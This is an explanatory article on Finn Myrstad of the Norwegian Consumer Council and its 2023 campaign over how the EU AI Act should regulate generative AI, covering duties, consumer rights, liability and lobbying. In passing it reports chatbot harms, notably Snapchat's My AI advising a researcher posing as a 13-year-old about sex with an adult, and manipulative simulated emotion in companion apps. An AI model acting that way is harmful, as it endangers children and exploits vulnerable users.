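# Finn Myrstad on the EU AI Act and the regulation of generative AI

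## Myrstad, the Consumer Council and the law under negotiation

Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad is Director of Digital Policy at the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), Norway's publicly funded, independent consumer organisation. While the European Union negotiated its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2023 and 2024, he argued that the law should impose duties on the companies behind generative AI and give consumers enforceable rights. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in training data. Myrstad distrusted self-regulation, in which companies write or adopt voluntary rules that no public authority can enforce with penalties. He also wanted authorities to apply existing laws without waiting for the new one. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026 through the AI Omnibus, which delayed some of its main duties.

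Myrstad has held his post since April 2013, according to his own online profile, *Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad*. He leads a team that researches, campaigns and goes to court, and he speaks for it in the media. His Norwegian title, "fagdirektør", roughly means "director of a specialist field"; he does not head the organisation. His degrees are in EU politics and business, and from 2020 to 2022 he sat on a privacy commission appointed by the Norwegian government. According to the OECD's speaker biography, also titled *Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad*, his work before generative AI covered internet-connected toys, the user terms of apps, online tracking and "dark patterns" (designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make).

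He also holds office in the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a forum in which American and European consumer organisations have agreed joint recommendations to their governments since 1998. In October 2023, while the AI Act was under negotiation, TACD reported an award to him as co-chair of its digital policy committee. The EU co-chair of the whole network was then Monique Goyens, the head of BEUC, the Brussels federation of consumer organisations, according to TACD's *Speakers Biographies* (2023). TACD later announced his election to its steering committee and named him as an incoming co-chair of the network. TACD's *Who's who* now lists him as co-chair of the network and interim EU co-chair of the digital committee, although further down the same page it lists his colleague Linn Høgåsen in the committee post.

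### A state-funded critic

The Norwegian state set up the Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) in 1953. The council sits under the Ministry of Children and Families, which appoints its board, but the minister is not responsible for the council's opinions, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2023* (2024). Its statutes require it to promote consumers' interests in politics. It also advises individual consumers, sits on complaints boards and runs price comparison websites. In 2023 it had 100 employees, equivalent to 72 full-time staff.

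The state granted the Consumer Council NOK 135.1 million for 2026, of which 34.6 million was for the comparison websites. In the annual funding letter, *Tildelingsbrev til Forbrukerrådet 2026* (2026), the ministry names a stronger position for consumers in the digital economy as one of its goals and expects the Council to contribute to it. The ministry declines to set any targets for the advocacy work, because the statutes leave the Council free to choose its causes. The Council already had this freedom in 1955, when it bought about 1,000 eggs and found that the industry's quality-marked eggs were no better than the rest, and in Oslo were worse. A member of parliament, himself a farmer, demanded that the minister discipline the Council. She replied that the statutes gave no ministry the power to instruct it.

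The Consumer Council has no power to ban practices or impose fines. It publishes research and then complains to the bodies that do. In 2020, for example, it reported the dating app Grindr to Norway's data protection authority for sharing personal data unlawfully. The authority fined Grindr NOK 65 million, and an appeals board upheld the fine in September 2023. (The Council also took money for that case from a private foundation, the Digital Freedom Fund, so its funding is not purely public.) Myrstad's insistence on well-resourced enforcement agencies makes sense because, without them, complaints from an organisation like his achieve nothing.

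### Why Brussels mattered to Oslo

Norway is outside the EU and has no vote on its laws, but it adopts much EU legislation through the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. At first it was uncertain whether the AI Act would be included. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not mark its proposal as relevant to the EEA. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, did so in December 2022, and a Norwegian government working group reached the same conclusion in autumn 2023. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian page that tracks the Act, reproduces the ministry's analysis. Norway must incorporate the regulation without changes other than technical adaptations, and only in the fields that the EEA agreement covers, which exclude police cooperation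 and border control.

A Norwegian consumer group that disliked the AI Act's wording had to seek changes before the EU adopted it. The Norwegian government's consultation opened on 21 November 2025, well over a year later. By then Norwegians could still discuss who should supervise the Act in Norway, but they had little room to discuss what it should require of OpenAI or Google.

The Consumer Council had access to the negotiations through BEUC, which it joined in 1994. BEUC represents 45 national consumer organisations from 31 countries in Brussels.

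### How the Act sorts AI

The Commission's basic idea was to regulate AI according to the danger of its use. Europalov describes the result as a pyramid.

Prohibited uses are at the top and include AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, "social scoring" of citizens, and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places.

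High-risk systems are the next tier down, and most of the Act's duties concern them. These are AI systems for uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", roughly the company that trains or adapts the AI. It must manage foreseeable risks, train the system on good-quality data, document the system and design it so that a human can understand and override it. Before going on sale, the system needs a conformity assessment and a CE mark, the label also found on toys and kettles. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

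A third level carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be able to know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) must label it. The Act sets no special product requirements for the rest, which is most AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
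| 6 December 2022 | The Council of the EU settles its negotiating position |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes on its position |
| 20 June 2023 | The Consumer Council publishes *Ghost in the machine* |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council of the EU reach a deal |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council of the EU gives the last approval |
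| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal |

ChatGPT arrived nineteen months after the proposal and fitted none of these levels well. The scheme depends on knowing what a system is for, which is easy with software that detects early cancers. But a large language model can write a poem, answer a customer's complaint or rank job applicants, and it would fall under almost no rules in the first case and the full high-risk regime in the last. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (2023) states that developers of a general-purpose model find it "extremely difficult or impossible" to foresee how people will use and abuse it. That is a little too strong, since the report also describes how companies fit content filters to their models, which requires anticipating some abuse. Still, a duty to manage foreseeable risks gives weak guidance when the range of uses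 is open.

A second problem was who should answer for what. The Consumer Council traced a chain from the party that assembles the training data, through the developer of the basic model and any company that adapts it, to the deployer (the company or public body that uses the AI in its own service) and finally the consumer. A firm that puts someone else's model into a recruitment tool may be responsible for a high-risk system whose training data it has never seen. A closed model runs on its owner's servers, so outsiders learn how it works only if the owner tells them. Anyone can download an open model and strip out the safeguards, and its original developer can do almost nothing about it.

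The European Parliament responded in June 2023 by voting for rules on "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The final Act covers roughly the same models in a separate chapter, where it calls them "general-purpose AI models". In between, Parliament, the Council of the EU and the Commission negotiated the final text in a closed process called the trilogue. The Consumer Council published its contribution six days after Parliament's vote, too late to influence Parliament's position but in time for most of the trilogue.

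### The making of *Ghost in the machine*

The Consumer Council wrote *Ghost in the machine* between February and May 2023 and included nothing published after 1 June. It had help from BEUC, the German consumer federation vzbv, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the digital rights group Access Now and researchers at the University of Bergen, among others. *Ghost in the machine* calls its descriptions a snapshot of an emerging technology, and some are now out of date. Google's chatbot is still called Bard, and most of the video generators mentioned had only been announced.

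The first of its four chapters explains the technology, the second describes harms, the third goes through the laws that might apply, and the last makes recommendations. The AI Act takes up only about three pages of the third chapter, which also covers data protection, consumer law, product safety, competition, content moderation, liability and industry standards. The report treats the Act as one instrument among several, and calls for both stronger obligations for developers and deployers and immediate enforcement of existing law.

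The harms fall under nine headings. The first covers structural problems: a few big companies controlling the models, systems too opaque for anyone to be held accountable, and the tendency to sell software as a solution to social problems. Manipulation covers false but convincing answers, chatbots made to seem human, deepfakes and AI-generated advertising. The remaining headings are bias, discrimination and content moderation; privacy; security holes and fraud; the replacement of human staff who deal with consumers; energy and water use; exploited workers and lost jobs; and intellectual property. Not all of this is consumer protection in the usual sense, and a law that classifies products by risk could address only part of it. Some of these issues have stayed on the organisation's agenda. Kaldestad (2026) reported in *Forbrukerrådet vil lovfeste retten til å snakke med et menneske* that the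 Consumer Council called in November 2026 for a legal right to reach a human customer adviser, after finding that only four per cent of consumers want a chatbot as their point of contact when they need help.

The Consumer Council's report deliberately left out artificial general intelligence, which it defined as systems that match human beings across intellectual tasks. It said that such systems did not exist and that warnings about a threat to humanity's survival could draw attention away from existing problems such as discrimination and privacy breaches. The choice of subject is easy to defend for a consumer organisation in the spring of 2023, but the argument is weaker, because the two concerns do not have to compete. The Council wanted technical and regulatory scrutiny of general-purpose models before their wide adoption, and people who worry about much more capable AI want that too.

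Fourteen other organisations joined the launch on 20 June and backed the demand that policymakers and regulators act, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's press release, *New report* (2023). TACD's version of the release, *Generative AI threatens consumer rights*, has fifteen, probably because someone counted the Consumer Council twice. Most of the organisations were national consumer groups, including groups from Italy, Latvia and Iceland. The list names no American group separately, but American groups took part through TACD, whose US members wrote to President Biden asking for enforcement of existing laws. One of the fourteen, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, had contributed to the report's text, so the support was not entirely independent of the research. The Consumer Council later presented its findings to authorities in Norway, Denmark and the EU.

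### Whose words

The contents of *Ghost in the machine* should be attributed to the Norwegian Consumer Council rather than to Myrstad. It was published in the organisation's name, and its introduction thanks outside contributors but does not name the staff who wrote it. One of them was probably Høgåsen, whom TACD describes as co-author of reports on several subjects, including generative AI. Myrstad is the only person named on the Council's download page, whose title is misspelt *Ghost in the macine* (2023). As head of the digital team, he can hardly have disagreed with the main demands, but that does not mean he wrote the text.

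In the press release, Myrstad said that history had shown "we cannot trust the big tech companies to fix this on their own", that technology is not "some uncontrollable force", and that existing laws could deal with many of the problems. He said the AI Act would have a significant impact, but that people were already using the technology and national authorities had to fill the gap in the meantime.

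Ursula Pachl, then deputy director general of BEUC, made the sharper remarks about the Act in the same release. She wanted it "as watertight as possible" and called on the EU institutions to resist lobbying by Big Tech. She also argued for enforcing existing law, in terms close to Myrstad's. TACD's version omits her opening quotation and the words that introduce her, so "says Pachl" appears without explanation between two statements by Myrstad. Her quotations are evidence of BEUC's position. They fit what Myrstad argued, and his employer chose to print them beside his, but he made no specific demand about the wording of the Act in his own quotations that day.

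## What he wanted the Act to require: duties for companies and rights for consumers

Unless otherwise attributed, the duties and rights below are the Consumer Council's demands in *Ghost in the machine*, not Myrstad's own words. BEUC pushed for a shorter list, article by article, during the trilogue.

### A duty at every link

The Norwegian Consumer Council wanted obligations on every company in the chain, from those that assemble the data sets to those that deploy the system, because harm can begin at any stage and the company closest to the consumer often cannot see where. One company may fill several of these roles.

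LAION, a German non-profit, compiled the training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion as a list of links to images, and some of the links led to confidential medical information. Stability AI trained the model and released it openly, so a stranger can retrain it to make sexual images of a private person. A rule for Stability AI alone would not cover LAION or whoever does the retraining.

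With closed models, the developer and the company using the model may each lack information the other has. Klarna, a payments and shopping company, had announced that it would use ChatGPT to recommend products. If the recommendations were skewed, Klarna would need information from OpenAI to explain them to its customers, while OpenAI would not necessarily know how Klarna was using its model. The Consumer Council thought it "entirely plausible" that such services should not be on the market at all without that information.

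The Consumer Council also argued that companies must deal with significant risks while they develop a system, not when they put it on sale or afterwards. This is right for some risks but goes too far as a general rule. Bias in the training data spreads to every product that uses the model, and a software firm further down the chain can test for it but cannot choose the data again. But whether a chatbot is suitable for a debt advice line depends on the deployer, and the Council's own recommendations require deployers to assess that.

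Those recommendations put duties on developers and deployers, with no separate category for those who assemble data sets. They make developers responsible for the data they use, which is workable because a developer can refuse a bad data set, but an assembler such as LAION could go on publishing one. Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, later divided the chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, also without a separate category for assemblers. The Consumer Council insisted that companies must never use disclosures to shift responsibility onto users.

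### Three drafts

The Commission's 2021 draft covered a broad range of software but put obligations on very little of it and gave consumers very few rights. Apart from its transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, the draft regulated generative AI only in listed high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Consumer Council pointed out that the draft also stopped member states from adding obligations of their own.

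The Council of the EU addressed the gap in December 2022. Its text defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that the provider intends for widely applicable functions, such as generating video or answering questions. High-risk duties would apply to any such system that might be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one, but they would not apply directly. According to *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, a later implementing act would specify how they applied, after a detailed impact assessment. A provider could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in "good faith".

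The Consumer Council objected that everything depended on the words "good faith". No developer of a general-purpose model can guarantee that no employer will ever rank job applicants with it. If good faith requires that guarantee, the exemption never applies and every generative system must meet all the high-risk requirements. If a sentence in the instructions is enough, developers will add one and change nothing else. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* contains the same complaint about developers who shed responsibility with a "boilerplate legal disclaimer". A possible middle reading is that good faith requires the provider to enforce a ban on high-risk uses. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers could do some of that enforcement, but the developer of an open model could not.

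Parliament voted for a different approach in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Every provider of a foundation model would have duties, whether it sold the model alone or inside a product, and whether the model was open or closed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Generative AI specific regulation* lists these duties. Providers would have to show that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would have to control the quality of their data and keep the model predictable, interpretable and open to correction throughout its life. Providers of generative models would also have to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

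The text that the European Parliament adopted also added duties for deployers. Before first using most high-risk systems, a deployer would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Larger deployers would have to notify the supervisory authority and, as far as possible, consult representatives of the people affected, allowing six weeks for a reply. A deployer with no workable plan for reducing the harm would have to refrain from using the system.

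The Consumer Council called Parliament's position a significant improvement on the Commission's. BEUC agreed and in July 2023 asked negotiators to follow Parliament on most points, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*.

### What companies would have to do

The Consumer Council's own list was longer than Parliament's. It distributed the work roughly as follows.

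| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Developers of base models | Register each model in a central public system |
| All developers | Answer for the data they use and document how they clean and label it |
| Deployers | Assess risks before use, reduce them, and monitor the effect on consumers afterwards |
| Deployers of consumer services | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and disclose commercial influence on what it produces |
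| Developers and deployers | Publish their risk assessments, in a short version for consumers and a detailed one for experts; involve the groups affected; report energy use, water use and emissions |

The duty to disclose commercial influence deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a search engine shows a shopper a list of coffee machines, while a chatbot may name only one. Companies were already planning to put advertising in chatbots when the Consumer Council raised the issue. Microsoft announced in March 2023 that it would put paid advertisements in its Bing chatbot, and Google announced similar plans in May.

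It also called for independent researchers, authorities and other third parties to be able to audit the models, the training data, and the labelling and moderation practices. OpenAI had refused outside review, citing competition and safety. Researchers at Princeton suspected that the company was misrepresenting what its systems could do, but could not prove it without access. Safety is some reason not to publish everything, but a much weaker reason to refuse an audit, because an auditor can inspect a model without publishing it.

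The labelling duty looks weaker, partly because of the Consumer Council's own evidence. A screenshot removes the hidden data that marks an image as AI-generated, and cropping removes a visible mark. OpenAI's tool for recognising ChatGPT's text was 26 per cent accurate. Newspapers, advertisers and public bodies that intend to comply will therefore disclose AI-generated content, but fraudsters will ignore the duty and authorities will find breaches hard to prove.

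The Consumer Council's most unusual demand was a ban on certain manipulative techniques in chatbots that imitate people. This might include significant restrictions on first-person language, emojis and simulated emotion, with stricter limits for children. The Council did not think it was enough to tell users they were talking to an AI. In the 1960s people attributed feelings to ELIZA, a simple chatbot, even after learning that it had none. Replika, an app that simulates a partner and sells extras such as a virtual marriage, was always presented as AI. Some users were still heartbroken when its owner cut back the features in 2023, after the Italian data protection authority had found a breach of privacy law.

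These cases support the claim that a label does not protect a lonely user, but not the Consumer Council's broader statement that simulated emotion is "inherently manipulative". A language tutor that plays an irritated waiter, for example, simulates emotion without manipulating anyone. The recommendation itself is more careful because it allows the restrictions to depend on context and purpose.

The Consumer Council tentatively proposed prior approval, saying it "might be necessary" for uses that could exploit or discriminate against consumers, especially children. Snapchat's My AI is a good argument for it. The company gave the chatbot to all its users within months of launch, and My AI advised a researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl about sex with a 31-year-old. A modest test before release should have caught that. It is harder to decide which products would have to wait for an authority's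 permission, and the Consumer Council offered only a broad category.

### What consumers could demand

The Consumer Council wanted people to have a right to an explanation, and a right to object, whenever a generative model makes a decision that significantly affects them. It wanted them to be able to reach a human at no extra cost where relevant, such as in customer service. It also wanted them to be able to have their personal data deleted from a model, complain to an authority or go to court, and obtain compensation, individually or as a group. The Council acknowledged that consumer law already contains many of these principles.

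Parliament's version was narrower in that it limited the right to an explanation, and the right to know that a system is in use, to high-risk systems. If an insurer's chatbot rejected a large travel claim, the customer would have a right to an explanation under the Consumer Council's proposal, but probably not under Parliament's, because the only types of insurance Parliament added to the high-risk list were health and life insurance.

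BEUC nevertheless defended the rights in Parliament's text as a minimum. In *AI Act* (2023), a letter to policymakers before the October trilogue, it also asked for a right to take a supervisory authority to court for failing to do its job. It wanted the AI Act added to the list of laws covered by the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which lets consumer organisations seek compensation or a court order on behalf of many people. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act were already on that list. Such collective redress matters most when many people each lose a small amount, since few would sue over ten euros alone. The December deal kept the right to complain and collective redress, according to BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023).

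Deletion is the hardest of these rights to deliver, because what a trained model has absorbed about a person is spread across its parameters and not held in a record that an employee can remove. The Consumer Council argued generally that lawmakers should decide what is necessary and not defer to the industry on what is feasible. That is reasonable, since the industry has an interest in calling things impossible. But a company that cannot delete the data will substitute something else, such as a filter that blocks the false statement and leaves the data in place. The Consumer Council did want authorities to be able to order the deletion of a whole system, which is feasible but drastic as a remedy for one person's complaint.

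### A false accusation under the liability rules of 2023

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells its users that a named accountant has been convicted of fraud, and she loses clients and sleeps badly as a result. Could she get compensation from the company behind the chatbot, even if she has never used it?

The Product Liability Directive of 1985 made producers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. Lawyers disagreed on whether software was a product. Even if it was, a false accusation is information, and the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in *VI v Krone* (2021), a case about a mistaken health tip in a newspaper, that the directive did not cover information. The directive also covered only material damage, which excluded her distress and the injury to her reputation.

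The Commission had proposed a revised directive that expressly included software and AI. The accountant would still not have to show fault, but she would have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. It was unclear whether *Krone* would apply to the new text, but this would hardly have affected a claim for her distress, because the proposal still excluded non-material harm.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, looked more promising because it would cover non-material harm where national law allowed compensation for it. But she would have to prove fault by showing that the operator had broken EU rules such as the AI Act. The evidence would be in the company's files, and few people have the technical and legal knowledge to understand it. The proposal would presume causality, but only for claimants who had already established fault. Her case would fall under national law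 anyway, because the proposal did not harmonise claims over inaccurate information.

The Consumer Council concluded that neither version of the product liability rules suited generative AI. It wanted the AI Liability Directive to drop the fault requirement for consumers and reverse the burden of proof.

The example also shows how much the rights depended on the duties, since a developer without duties is hard to sue if fault means breaking a rule. Under the Council of the EU's text, a developer with a valid disclaimer would have owed none of the high-risk duties. Under Parliament's text, the accountant could at least have argued that the developer had neglected a foreseeable risk. Liability without fault would spare her from having to prove fault, but the developer would then pay for every harmful mistake its language model made, and even a careful developer cannot fully prevent such mistakes.

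### The industry's case for regulating uses

Industry associations wanted the Act to stay as the Commission had designed it. In November 2023, 33 of them signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), which argued for regulating high-risk uses rather than particular technologies. Four days later, six more associations, representing European and international IT companies, made a similar case in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). On this view, a model's risk depends entirely on its use, and the law should regulate only dangerous uses.

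The Consumer Council also asked for technology-neutral rules, so that principle does little to settle its disagreement with the industry associations. They disagree over who can fix a problem, and a deployer often cannot do it alone. The associations partly conceded this when BSA and its co-signatories wanted the Act to guarantee that model providers share information about capabilities and limitations with deployers, which would require a duty on the providers. DIGITALEUROPE would let companies allocate responsibilities among themselves, an option the Consumer Council also mentioned, but a small firm negotiating with OpenAI will mostly accept what OpenAI offers.

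The second argument was about cost. DIGITALEUROPE warned that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI-enabled product on the market. That figure comes from a study for the Commission's original proposal, which had no duties for foundation models, so it reflects the cost of the use-based system the associations were defending. It shows that small firms would feel any further burden, but duties on large model developers might relieve them of some of the work.

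European companies had raised a broader worry in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, that Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily whatever their use, and endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the think tank Bruegel, warned that imposing every obligation on every provider could impede innovation and entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This objection was more awkward for the Consumer Council, which had itself complained about the concentration of power in a few companies. The duties it wanted would increase that concentration if compliance costs drove smaller rivals out of the market.

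Bruegel proposed applying the full rules only to "systemic" models. A reprint of the piece, World Commerce Review's *Adapting the EU AI Act to deal with generative AI*, gives two reasons: the companies behind such models can better afford to comply, and a lapse by a small firm with few customers does less damage.

### BEUC's opposite complaint

By October 2023 the trilogue was moving towards tiers of this kind. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, said the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU was seeking a middle ground between the governments' "hands-off approach" and Parliament's common rules for all generative systems. On 23 October, the day before a meeting that many expected to be decisive, BEUC criticised the compromise in *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023), citing leaked documents. It feared that only systems from very large companies would face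 adequate rules, while many others would face only weak transparency requirements. Ursula Pachl said consumers need protection whether the company is large or small.

BEUC had set out the reasoning three weeks earlier, arguing that rules only for high-risk uses would hardly affect ChatGPT or Replika, and that rules only for large companies would miss harmful products from small ones. It noted that OpenAI itself had been little known until recently. BEUC also opposed letting developers decide that a system on the high-risk list was not high-risk, and wanted emotion recognition to be at least added to that list.

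Mangin reported in *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations* that some fifteen start-up associations published a letter on the same day as BEUC's press release. Like BEUC, they found the plans for general-purpose AI unclear, but they thought the obligations too heavy. DIGITALEUROPE soon added that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable". BEUC and the industry groups both disliked the tiers, and negotiators could not satisfy one side without further upsetting the other.

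BEUC was right that a company's size is a poor guide to harm. A small app can do serious damage to the people who depend on it, and many small providers together can reach as many consumers as one large one. But BEUC's best example, Replika, is a consumer product, and its problems lay largely in how the company designed and sold it. Limits on human-like design, or a duty on every deployer to assess risks, would cover such an app regardless of who built the underlying model. The example gives less support for imposing the full set of model-level duties on every small developer.

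## Lobbying, voluntary codes and the laws already in force

Myrstad also argued that companies had not corrected themselves in the past and that a voluntary code would not make them, because nobody could enforce it. He thought authorities had to use existing laws because the Act would take years to apply. In the Norwegian Consumer Council's press release of June 2023, he warned that "the harms will occur now" and asked national authorities for "robust enforcement". He was fairly optimistic, saying "We are in the driver seat if we choose to be."

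Myrstad saw social media as the precedent. On 29 November 2023 he presented *Ghost in the machine* to the Danish parliament's digital committee, and one slide from his employer, the Norwegian Consumer Council, read "We must learn from our social media disaster". The slide lists no reasons, but the council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024) gives some. In it, the council's executive director, Inger Lise Blyverket, recalled the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Meta's surveillance-based advertising and its use of people's photos to develop facial recognition.

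This history is good evidence that companies which make their money from personal data will not restrain themselves. It is less encouraging about existing law, because social media companies have had laws to obey since at least 2018 and the authorities were slow to enforce them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, and the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint about Meta the same day. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that nearly seven years later an EU court ruled that the Irish data protection authority had acted unlawfully by refusing to investigate the complaint.

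### A pact before the law

In spring 2023 the Commission was planning a voluntary pact with AI companies for the period before the Act applied, and EU policymakers reportedly wanted a code of conduct within months. The Norwegian Consumer Council objected that the Commission could not be impartial in the trilogue while negotiating with the companies on the same subject, and that companies such as Google would gain another opportunity to lobby. It also objected that the code would come before the law it was supposed to match, and would depend more on what companies found feasible and profitable than on consumers' rights.

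There was a conflict of interest, although the Commission could have avoided most of it by waiting for the trilogue to end. The objection to the timing is weaker. The Consumer Council itself estimated that the Act would not fully apply before April or May 2026, and the law would then override a code that was too lax. Such a code would do lasting damage mainly if negotiators copied it into the Act.

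The Consumer Council criticized industry guidelines for settling on the lowest common denominator and lacking independent oversight and adequate enforcement. It still wanted technical standards and certification schemes to help companies comply, provided that civil society took part and lawmakers did not leave human rights questions to standards bodies.

Google argued for codes in an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Google thought methods for testing models were changing so fast that any fixed in law would be out of date. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, had no settled standards for how much access testers should have or which weaknesses to look for, and there might not be enough qualified testers. Experts can revise a code much faster than Parliament can amend a regulation.

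This is a good reason to leave the choice of tests to a code, but it does not justify making testing voluntary. A law can require companies to assess their models and let a code describe how, which is roughly the role of the code of practice under the adopted Act. Google wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to work out the evaluations that would determine which models were covered, so companies would have helped to decide whether the rules applied to them.

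### The calls for a pause

The Norwegian Consumer Council was sceptical of both the voluntary codes and the calls to halt the development of advanced AI. A halt to new models would do nothing about the products built on GPT-4, which people were already using. The Council also feared that such calls would distract from present harms.

In the best-known of these calls, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, signatories asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not agree quickly. They also wanted dedicated AI regulators, audits, watermarks and liability for harm, all of which resemble the Consumer Council's demands. These further requests make it hard to argue that the signatories were indifferent to present harms.

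The Consumer Council was right that the pause alone would not have helped anyone whom ChatGPT had already defamed. But a pause can evidently be a consumer protection measure too. The Council's report describes, without criticism, a March 2023 complaint in which the Center for AI and Digital Policy used ordinary consumer law to ask the US Federal Trade Commission for a moratorium on commercial releases beyond GPT-4.

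### What the lobbying evidence shows

The Consumer Council warned in June 2023 that lobbying would increase in the last stage of the negotiations. It relied on Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors and campaigns against corporate lobbying. Bram Vranken, a campaigner there, later published the group's count of meetings in the Social Europe article *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. In 2023, up to when he wrote, 66 per cent of European Parliament members' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, up from 56 per cent in 2019–22. The share was 86 per cent for high-level Commission officials. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day.

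These figures show who had access, but not what anyone asked for or whether they got it. "Corporate interests" can include firms that disagree with Google, such as companies that buy its models and want more information about them. A majority of meetings with industry is also unsurprising for a law that regulates industry. Parliament voted for the strictest of the three drafts in the same year that two thirds of its AI meetings were with companies. The Commission's 86 per cent is more worrying, because it leaves only 14 per cent of meetings for everyone else.

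In its paper, Google asked negotiators to reject a planned tier for general-purpose systems "at scale" and to confine the regulation of general-purpose AI to high-risk uses. It argued that mandatory external testing regardless of risk would be unworkable, and that authorities should get access to proprietary systems only as a last resort. Vranken accused the big companies of publicly calling for regulation while privately resisting any rules for foundation models. The paper largely supports this accusation, but "any" is too strong because Google was prepared to accept an extra tier based on measured capabilities.

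Google made some good arguments, including that a threshold based on computing power would treat two models alike if they used the same amount in training, even if one had careful testing and clean data and the other had neither. It preferred something like crash tests for cars. BEUC also thought that size was a poor guide to harm, but it concluded that more models needed binding rules, while Google concluded that fewer did.

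### Three governments against binding rules

On 10 November 2023 the trilogue stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused stricter rules for foundation models. Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU had proposed that the most powerful models be red-teamed before release and externally audited afterwards. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. He also thought the proposal would move the costs of compliance and liability from the model companies to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that adapt their models.

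Bareis and Vranken attribute the governments' position partly to Europe's own AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister in charge of Mistral's EU relations, helped initiate the open letter in which European companies attacked Parliament's text. This is stronger evidence of influence than a count of meetings, since it identifies a person, a demand and a government that adopted much the same position. But it does not prove that lobbying changed anyone's mind, because the French government wanted a domestic rival to OpenAI and so had its own reasons to spare Mistral.

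Some of the most effective pressure in this episode came from small European firms, which complicates the usual account of Big Tech lobbying and Europe resisting. American companies benefited from that pressure, but it partly failed because the December deal kept binding duties for general-purpose models.

### Four laws and a list of requests

Myrstad's slides for the Danish committee listed laws that already applied. His employer had examined four of them most closely for this purpose.

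| Law | Possible use against generative AI | What authorities can order | Main doubt in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Training on personal data without a legal basis; false statements about people | A halt to processing, erasure, fines | Whether companies can correct or delete data in a trained model |
| Consumer law | Hidden advertising; chatbots that exploit a user's weaknesses | An end to misleading or aggressive practices, fines | Whether it covers taking people's time and attention as well as their money |
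| Product safety | Dangerous advice; damage to mental health | Withdrawal or recall | Whether the rules of the time covered software; their replacement, due at the end of 2024, did |
| Competition | Dominant firms that favour their own chatbots | An end to the conduct, fines | How to define a market that is still forming |

In April 2023, two months before the launch of *Ghost in the machine*, BEUC asked Europe's product safety and consumer authorities to investigate the risks of generative AI, according to its *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023). The Italian competition authority has since used competition rules to act over the way Meta built its AI chatbot into WhatsApp, which Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access and the DMA's Centralised Enforcement* discusses.

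The Norwegian Consumer Council said that agencies needed more staff with technical skills to enforce the laws, and expert groups to support them. It also called for joint investigations by several agencies, perhaps under a coordinator for algorithmic enforcement. It wanted agencies to be able to monitor models after release, recall products, order companies to delete all or part of an unlawful system, and impose fines large enough to deter others. The US Federal Trade Commission had already made companies delete algorithms built on unlawfully collected data.

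These requests qualify the claim that authorities could act at once. An agency can open an investigation immediately with its current staff, but it cannot inspect a large language model without people who understand the technology, and several of the listed powers might need new legislation.

### An answer from Copenhagen

After Myrstad's presentation, the Danish committee asked the government to comment on his eight recommendations, which were essentially the consumer rights in *Ghost in the machine*. Marie Bjerre (2023), the digital minister, replied on 22 December that they framed some of the challenges quite well. She agreed that effective enforcement of existing and future law was essential. She wrote that most of the recommendations were already covered or would be covered by coming legislation, including the AI Act, which she thought struck the right balance.

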